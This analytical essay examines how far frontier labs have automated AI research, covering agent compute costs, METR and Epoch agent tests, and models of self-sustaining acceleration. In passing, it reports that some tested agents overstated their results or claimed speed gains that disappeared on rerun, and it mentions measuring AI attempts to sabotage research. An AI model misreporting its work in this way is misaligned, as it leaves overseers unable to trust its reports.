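OpenAI's figures allow a rough minimum. The heaviest tenth of its researchers each used at least $7,000 a day, and the next four-tenths each used at least $600. Even if everyone else used nothing, the average would be:

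(0.1 × $7,000) + (0.4 × $600) = $940 a day

A lab with 1,000 such researchers (an invented number) would spend at least $235 million on computing for agents in a working year. If its research compute cost $12 billion a year, which is about Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026, agents would account for at least 2% of that. The true share could be several times higher, because a few people may use far more than $7,000 a day. It could also be lower, because this estimate uses customer prices instead of the lab's actual costs.

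If a 2% share in August doubled every month, it would reach 32% by December and 64% in January. Growth would have to slow before then unless the lab bought chips at the same rate, because the agents would otherwise crowd out the experiments they are supposed to run. At that point, the lab would have to choose between giving its agents more time to think and giving them more chips to test their ideas. That choice would matter as much to its research as the choice between research and customers.

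### Code that AI wrote and research that it led

Anthropic's best-known measure of automation is the share of its code that Claude writes. The figure was over 80% by June, and the company reported over 90% for September in its share-offering filing. The measure includes only code that staff have accepted into the company's systems, not drafts they threw away. At Google, AI generates about half of new code, according to figures from its parent company, Alphabet, cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

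The amount of code has grown even more than Claude's share of it. Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In June it had reported an eightfold rise, but that was relative to an average over several years, so the two figures don't show how much output grew over the summer. Neither is a good measure of progress, and OpenAI warns that such counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The safety threshold that Anthropic says it has met concerns only a doubling in the pace of progress, far less than the 45-fold increase in code.

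Anthropic also made an estimate that comes closer to measuring research itself: how much of its model development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models, which may overrate work like their own. Such a large rise is probably still real, unless the overrating also increased greatly over those six months.

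The share of tasks that Claude leads doesn't measure its share of the progress. If those tasks used to take 26% of the staff's time and Claude now needed no help with them, the staff could do the same mix of research about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). In practice they have to supervise Claude, so the gain should be smaller.

Researchers' own estimates are higher. In the system card (a technical report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated a productivity gain of around fourfold, while respondents to a METR survey estimated around twofold. Both organisations advise great caution, because it is hard to know how long a job would have taken without AI. In an earlier METR experiment, people with AI help did worse than people without it. Anthropic also asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher if engineers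 spent three months improving the tools around it, and only four said yes.

### Speeding up a small model

An outside test can avoid some of these problems by giving agents a research task and measuring what they achieve. METR's comparison of people and agents used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

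METR first estimated how much it costs for people to make an improvement. It interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their improvements, which had taken about 24 hours of work each and together cut the training time by nearly 10%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every other entry. It settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It left out the cost of chips because each contestant had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on them in total.

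METR then had six AI models try to improve on the record from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 chips for experiments. The gains that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 reported disappeared when METR reran their programs. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%.

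The agents were a better buy than people only on small budgets. METR calls the amount of spending at which people catch up with an agent its "expenditure horizon". This was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

These horizons depend heavily on what people cost.

| Assumed cost of a 1% gain by people | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
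| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks its middle figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because the figure leaves out much of the time contestants spent reading and talking about ideas, and the work of scientists whose papers they drew on. One contestant had spent about 500 hours on this kind of background thinking in a year. If people really cost $10,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8 would have been at least as good value as they were across its whole budget.

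Chips for running experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant use of all 32. A more economical setup would produce the same discoveries for less money, but METR doubts it would lead to many more of them. The contestants said they had been short of ideas rather than compute, and the agents seem to have been too. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of which varied the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of feeding text to the chips, which GPT-5.5 found by studying how long each step of training took.

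A lab can save money with agents like these by using them first and people afterwards. Suppose an agent finds the first 1% gain in a program for $500 but would need $6,000 to find the next, while people would charge $2,500 for each. Using the agent for the first gain and people for the second saves the lab $2,000 over using people for both. The lab can't repeat this saving by running the agent again on the same program, because only the early gains are easy. But it could make similar savings on many other programs, and a large lab has thousands.

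### Inventing a method and answering an open question

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that asks agents to invent a new way to train a model, which is harder than tuning a program. Epoch AI chose a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Agents that had never seen the paper about this technique had to find their own method that improved a model by as much, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments.

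Of the two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent methods.

The comparison is harsh in that Epoch AI measured the agents against a technique that had worked well enough to publish, and most research ideas never get that far. A human team with the same budget and no knowledge of the paper might also have fallen well short. The test also covers only one invention, and the score could have been very different with another paper. Still, the test shows that labs can't yet count on getting a method this good by paying an agent for a few days' work.

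Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. The questions came from two unpublished research projects, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the projects' original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, but the pattern matches OpenAI's experience, in which agents write the code and fix technical problems while people do the planning.

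Together, the three tests suggest that in 2026 agents can take over a great deal of engineering and find small improvements cheaply, but are much weaker at coming up with a new method or judging whether they have answered the question. The tests don't count the cost of checking results. Because agents can overstate what they found, somebody has to check every report, and that work grows in proportion to the number of experiments. All three tests also used models working alone, whereas labs mostly have researchers choose the ideas and leave the rest to agents. A good researcher working this way could get much more from the same models.

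The test results also go out of date quickly. The models that METR tested in July went from finding nothing to finding a gain worth one or two human contributions, and newer models have come out since. A lab deciding how much to invest in agents would care more about that improvement than about the results from any one month.

### Whether spending is moving toward research

Anthropic's accounts show how much of its compute went to research in one half-year, but outsiders would need the same split for earlier years to know whether the share is rising. OpenAI's usage figures show rapid growth in its researchers' use of agents, but not how much compute this takes away from other work. Outsiders cannot use one company's data to fill the gaps in the other's, because the two may have divided their budgets quite differently.

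A week in August provides a small natural experiment. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computers after finding signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The company published the changes in its compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Compute for Astra-class models fell by 59%, while compute for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

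OpenAI's researchers evidently had other projects waiting. If serving customers had been the next best use for those chips, the company could have moved the chips out of research, but it moved very few. This is modest evidence that research doesn't just get the compute that customers leave over. But a week may be too short to prepare chips for serving customers, and the figures don't cover the rest of OpenAI's compute.

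All of OpenAI's departments have access to the same agents, and the company says that use has grown faster in research than in its other teams. In outside organisations, the share of active ChatGPT and Codex users who used Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to around 17% by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). AI is therefore automating work at the labs sooner than elsewhere, and research sooner than the labs' other work. This may be because researchers find coding agents more useful than lawyers or salespeople do. The Information reports that OpenAI concentrated on coding partly because it wanted an automated researcher, so the agents' usefulness to researchers is partly intended.

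Customers have hardly lost out so far. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute bill was almost four times as large. The company could not have sold so much more without serving far more customers or charging them far more. Most likely, customer use and research use of compute have both grown quickly, with research keeping the larger share at Anthropic and agents doing a growing share of the research. There is no sign in the figures that either lab has given up products to automate research faster. But the figures don't cover which skills the labs are training into their next models, where a shift toward research might show first.

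### The figures that labs could publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures of how far automation has gone and how it affects progress and human control. Nine of them relate most directly to spending, use and results.

| Measure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Compute used for each research activity | Whether running agents is replacing other uses of chips |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether chips are replacing staff in the budget |
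| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether the lab needs fewer people |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks they have handed over |
| Surveys of staff | How much faster each team thinks it works |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | How much AI adds to human work |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of ability | Whether algorithms are improving faster |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still choose the research |
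| Actions AI may take without approval | How closely people supervise it |

The other five measures are AI's scores on research tasks and four measures of misbehaviour and oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research and how many faults people miss in the AI's work.

Any one of these measures could mislead. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on researchers, so compute is 75% of the total. If chip prices then rise by half, compute becomes 82% of the total, although no agent has replaced anybody. The lab's headcount would help an outsider distinguish a price rise from automation, but headcount can mislead too, because a fast-growing lab may keep hiring while agents take over most of the work. Staff surveys and time records would show whether employees were still doing the same jobs.

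Labs have reasons to keep some of the figures private. A detailed breakdown of compute could show rivals which kinds of research a lab is prioritizing, and records of researchers' time raise privacy concerns. The paper therefore suggests that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive measures and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Meanwhile, outsiders could use public sources to estimate headcounts and how labs divide their compute.

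Cunningham and colleagues give a shorter list of what they most want to know: how fast algorithms are improving inside the labs, how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The division of spending would fill the gap in OpenAI's figures by showing what share of the research budget the agents account for after their monthly doubling.

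Some of this has begun to appear. In November OpenAI published a second report under the title *Research acceleration*, with sections on where researchers spend their time and how the use of agents compares with the cost of human labour. But each company still chooses what to measure and when to release it, and a lab whose automation was going badly, or faster than it wished to admit, could stop publishing. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still called an outside report on the labs' self-improvement work "a rare look".

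## What the direction of effort means for the timing of self-improvement

Figures on labs' spending and algorithms would be most useful for calculating whether labs meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even with a fixed number of staff and chips. A lab that favours customers makes the condition harder to meet in one way and easier in another, so its choice could bring acceleration closer or delay it.

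### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models add to the research effort. Each of these links has an elasticity. AI progress accelerates by itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than one:

return to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to algorithms > 1

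The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%. It already includes the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. At that return, each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, a lab needs twice as much effort to double it again in the same time.

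Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Scores have risen steadily with training compute. If better algorithms help as much as extra compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 in the formula (6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5).

Almost no evidence exists on how much extra research effort a more capable model provides. Cunningham and colleagues therefore work out how large the response would have to be:

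1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

The condition requires each extra point on the index to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

The following table assumes that a lab's staff and chips stay fixed, that gains compound continuously, and that doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery.

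| Extra research effort per point | Research effort after algorithms double in efficiency | Time the next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | unchanged | twice as long as the last |
| 9% | 1.5 times as much | a third longer |
| 15% | twice as much | about the same |
| 20% | 2.5 times as much | a fifth less |

The 9% in the table is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual gain so far. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 16 successive gains of 9% multiply to about four.

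### How uncertain the numbers are

The 15% threshold depends heavily on the return to research. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, in line with one estimate, while research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the loop would already be strong enough. If algorithms improved threefold while effort grew fivefold, the threshold would rise to about 23%. Epoch AI warns that estimates of algorithmic progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed.

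The 9% is probably too high as an average for the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that staff overestimated their gains. If the true gain was twofold, the average would be only about 4% per point. Staff were also describing their own work. Research needs chips as well as people, so a fourfold gain in staff productivity would raise total research effort less than fourfold.

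Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using labs' spending to estimate the gain. Older studies imply that one extra point is worth about 15 to 30% more compute for running AI agents. Multiplying this by the agents' share of research spending gives the gain in total research effort. If agents take 2% of the budget, the rough minimum calculated earlier for a lab with OpenAI's usage, each point adds at most 0.6%. For each point to add 15%, a lab would have to spend at least half of its research budget on agents.

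This method assumes that a lab has already bought as much agent time as is worth buying. A lab whose use of agents doubles every month clearly hasn't, so the low figure probably understates what the agents contribute. But the method shows how a lab's choices affect the condition, because managers decide how much of the budget to spend on agents.

The gain per point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average can also understate recent gains. If the first 12 of those 16 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the gain would have been about 6% per point over the first 12 and about 19% per point over the last four.

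### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether research is speeding up. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

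METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

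A doubled pace doesn't mean that the acceleration can sustain itself. While a lab keeps adding staff and chips, even a weak feedback loop makes progress faster. Leaving aside the effect of larger training runs, the long-run result in Cunningham and colleagues' model is:

pace with the loop = pace without it ÷ (1 − product of the three elasticities)

If the product is 0.5, half of what the condition requires, algorithmic progress eventually becomes twice as fast and stays that fast. METR's finding is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold.

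Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by much more than two. Larger training runs account for part of the growth in capability, so for capability to grow twice as fast, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, that speed-up requires a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, and Cotra puts the increase needed today at perhaps tenfold.

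Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models, which fits this estimate. This looks like a sharp rise from the fourfold gain reported in April, though the two reports may not be comparable. If they are comparable, and labour makes up half of research effort, the rise would meet the 15% threshold only if Anthropic's best models improved by no more than about four points between the reports. At the pace METR describes, they probably improved by more than that.

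Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration comes from AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he points out that a lab with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. In the model he uses, a fourfold increase in labour makes research about 2.1 times as fast, and a fourfold increase in research compute speeds it up by a further factor of 1.9. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is included. If he is right, much of the speed-up came from chips that customers and investors paid for.

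### Taking chips and paying for them

Serving customers uses chips that could have gone to research, but the effect on Anthropic's research is limited. Customers used less than a third of its compute in the first half of 2026, so giving their share to research would have increased research compute by less than half. If chips and labour matter equally, research would have gone at most about 22% faster. By comparison, Anthropic's whole compute bill almost quadrupled in a year, which it could hardly have afforded without customers or the investors they attracted.

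Customers also help pay for larger training runs. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, tripling the efficiency of algorithms each year adds about 7 points to the index, and increasing training compute four- or fivefold a year adds another 9 or 10. More than half of each year's progress therefore depends on a lab being able to buy more compute.

Two invented labs show how these effects compete. Both start with a yearly budget of 1. Lab A's budget doubles every year, and it puts half into automating research. Lab B courts customers, so its budget triples every year, but it puts only a quarter into automation. Growth is continuous, and one unit of effort means one unit of spending. By year *t*, they have put in:

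Lab A: 0.5 × (2^t − 1) ÷ ln 2

Lab B: 0.25 × (3^t − 1) ÷ ln 3

| Effort needed to automate research | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 5 units | 3.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 20 units | 4.8 years | 4.1 years |

Lab B starts spending more per year on automation after about 1.7 years, and its total spending catches up after about two and a half years. A lab that favours customers will reach full automation of research later if research is already close to that point, but it may get there first if much remains to be done.

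This result depends on whether Lab B's budget keeps growing faster. It also assumes that a dollar is equally useful in any year. If chip prices rose because every lab was buying, Lab B would get less from its later spending. But a later dollar could also buy much better agents.

### When progress pays for more chips

Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to a lab that uses the money from better models to buy compute. Their method comes from *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), in which Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model innovation as a network where progress in one part speeds up growth in others. Davidson and colleagues list the strength of every connection in a grid and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly all the feedback loops together reinforce growth. Progress accelerates if this number is greater than one.

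For an AI lab, this means adding up three kinds of feedback. Suppose each extra point of capability raises research effort by 9% and lets the lab spend 4% more (an invented figure), and that chips take two-thirds of the research budget.

| Feedback | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better models help with research | 0.09 × 6.5 | 0.59 |
| Extra money buys training compute | 0.04 × 6.5 | 0.26 |
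| Extra money buys research compute | 0.04 × ⅔ × 6.5 | 0.17 |
| Total | | 1.02 |

The lab just meets the condition, although better models alone provide little more than half of what it needs. In this example, a lab could also make up for a weaker research effect by earning more. If favouring customers reduced the gain in research effort from 9% to 8% per point of capability, the lab's budget would need to grow by only about 0.6 percentage points more per point.

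Revenue has been growing by more than 4% per point of capability. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. If capability rises by about 17 points a year, as in the calibration, then even if revenue only tripled each year, it would grow by more than 6% per point.

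That doesn't prove acceleration through spending has begun. Some of the revenue would have come anyway, as more businesses learned to use existing models. The formula also assumes that a lab's compute grows in step with its money, which cannot last when every lab bids for the same chips. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic and OpenAI have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute because they still use only part of it. Once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as manufacturers make chips. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes.

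This kind of acceleration is also not self-sustaining in the strict sense, because it would fade if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop within research. A lab can put a better algorithm to work within weeks but has to wait much longer for a new data centre.

Past automation suggests that a whole economy might speed up very slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which firms automate each task, in producing both goods and ideas, once machines can do it as cheaply as people. In the model, growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but output is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would have been at a constant growth rate.

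The delay comes from what Jones and Tonetti call weak links, the tasks that have improved least. As in Tadepalli's model of a lab, these tasks limit total output however fast the others improve. Jones and Tonetti also ran a version in which people keep a few tasks for ever and another in which automation eventually brings infinite income. The results of the two versions are very similar for the first 75 years.

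These numbers are tentative. Jones and Tonetti call their draft "very preliminary", partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how much work firms had already automated. They also assume that automation will continue much as it has. AI research has fewer physical tasks than the economy as a whole, so a lab could accelerate long before national output did. The slow growth of everything the lab has to buy, including electricity and chip factories, would then limit it.

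### Limits that incentives can't remove

A lab determined to automate its research still has to test its agents' ideas. How much testing slows the lab down depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments, for example by helping the lab choose better ones. The following table assumes that researchers and chips initially matter equally, then gives the lab many more researchers but no more chips.

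| Elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.3 times the research | 30 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 1.8 times | 2 times |

If AI researchers can't easily substitute for compute, even a million of them would only double the lab's output. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily one can replace the other from how labs responded to changes in their relative price, but the results were inconclusive. One difficulty, Cunningham and colleagues explain, is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the models. If small experiments are enough, chips that once ran a hundred tests can still run a hundred as models grow. But if a useful test has to be, say, a hundredth the size of the largest training run, making training runs ten times as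 large means each test needs ten times as much compute.

Labs can't free up many more chips for experiments by reallocating their research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the other 90% already went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a public model. To run many more experiments, a lab needs to buy chips or divert them from serving customers, so it still depends on demand.

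Each round of improvement also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of runaway growth, shows that progress can become infinite within a finite time only if the time each round takes rapidly approaches zero. Suppose every round doubles capability. If the rounds take 12 months, then six, then three and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If every round takes at least two months, because a lab has to train and test each model, capability can grow at most 64-fold a year. That would still be very fast, and growth could speed up further if later rounds brought larger gains.

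Customers' money could shorten some of these delays, for instance by paying for enough chips to run tests in parallel. But it can't shorten an experiment whose later steps depend on earlier ones. Automation could therefore speed up research many times over without causing an intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense.

### The sceptical case

The futurist Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress much faster than almost any other technology, but without a sudden leap to superintelligence. If the loop is this weak, each extra point on Cunningham and colleagues' scale would add only 1.5 to 3% to research effort. Over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, total research effort would have grown by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6,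 far less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes Naam's reasons. AI can automate only short pieces of research, and each increase in its ability brings a smaller speed-up than the last. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. In September, Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. Smith says the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas partly agree. They find that progress has accelerated, but that each unit has cost more and research ideas are probably getting harder to find.

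METR's assessment, published six weeks after Naam's essay, is the strongest reply to his point about acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that the public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability, but the unreleased ones make a steady acceleration much clearer. Naam's estimate that the loop has a tenth to a fifth of the required strength is also hard to reconcile with a doubled pace, because such a loop would make long-run progress only 11 to 25% faster. The lowest of METR's alternative estimates would fit this, but its central estimate would not, unless something other than AI caused most of the change or the speed-up is temporary.

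Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, offers a different reply. Smith quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from adding unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. In both fields, a system can check many of its answers and practise thousands of times. Patel also expects automated researchers to work much faster than people.

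The comparison works well for writing code and tuning programs, but less well for new training methods, which a lab can't check as easily as a formal proof. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. A lab could automate much of its own research before solving that problem for its customers, in which case the acceleration would be narrow.

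Naam is probably right that the loop was still below the threshold in September, but a gap of five to ten times looks too large. His point about resources remains strong. If keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute, a lab that neglected customers to focus on its research could soon run short of money.

### If demand falls short

A lab would not immediately lose its chips if demand fell. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at the third quarter's rate, it would bring in about $68 billion over the following 12 months. That would cover nearly all of the $69.8 billion it has to pay for compute, and it could pay the rest, along with its staff, from savings. It would then have chips it could no longer use profitably to serve customers, and research would be an obvious use for them.

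Suppose Lab B's growth ends after two years, when it still needs a little over 3 of the 5 units of effort required to automate research.

| What happens after two years | Time to reach 5 units |
|---|---|
| Budget keeps tripling, a quarter goes to automation | 2.9 years |
| Budget stops growing, a quarter goes to automation | 3.4 years |
| Budget stops growing, half goes to automation | 2.7 years |
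| Budget falls by two-thirds, half goes to automation | 4.1 years |

A pause in demand can therefore bring automation forward, if investors are willing to keep funding the lab while it moves idle chips to research. A collapse in demand delays automation even if the lab gives research a larger share of its resources. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs fund most of their budgets with money raised on investors' expectations rather than with current revenue. Disappointing sales would do the most damage if they convinced investors that later models won't sell either.

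A lab below the threshold would gradually slow down once it could no longer add staff or chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, with a gain of 9% per point, the next three doublings of algorithmic efficiency would take about 9, 12 and 16 months, compared with about 11, 22 and 44 months without help from AI. Capability growth would slow more than algorithmic progress, because training runs would stop growing too. If research effort also fell by half, each doubling would take twice as long.

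Above the threshold, the lab's progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed budget, as long as the lab could pay to run its existing chips. A fall in demand would therefore do much more to prevent self-sustaining acceleration if it came before the lab reached the threshold than after.

### A gradual or sudden switch to research

Labs would probably move compute to research gradually at first. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task when a machine costs the same as a worker, so productivity doesn't jump at the switch. It rises later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If labs automate research in the same way, they will hand over one kind of task at a time, and the return on research will rise in small steps.

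Customers differ in value too. Suppose four equal groups of customers earn a lab $1.40, $2.50, $5 and $12.70 for each dollar of compute. The average is $5.40, about the minimum for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Once research earns $1.50 per dollar of compute, the lab should drop the first group and keep the other three. It should drop all four only if research earns more than $12.70.

A sudden switch becomes more likely if the return on research rises as the lab adds chips. Giving up the first group of customers might then raise the return from $1.50 to $3, which would justify giving up the second group, and so on. Acemoglu's model includes a similar case, where research in the leading field gets easier so quickly that nearly all inventors move into it.

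Managers can also change their priorities long before they change their budgets. In his introduction to Naam's essay, Smith reproduces a post saying that, according to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, the company already ranks recursive self-improvement well above making models that sell. Yet OpenAI still serves more than a billion people a week.

Even if a lab shifts its compute gradually, its research could speed up suddenly. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, raising the product of the three elasticities from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the long-run pace of algorithmic progress from 2 times to 2.5 times what it would be without AI. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the pace from 5 times to 10 times. A lab that moved the same small share of its chips to research every month might see little change for a long time, then a large speedup within a few months.
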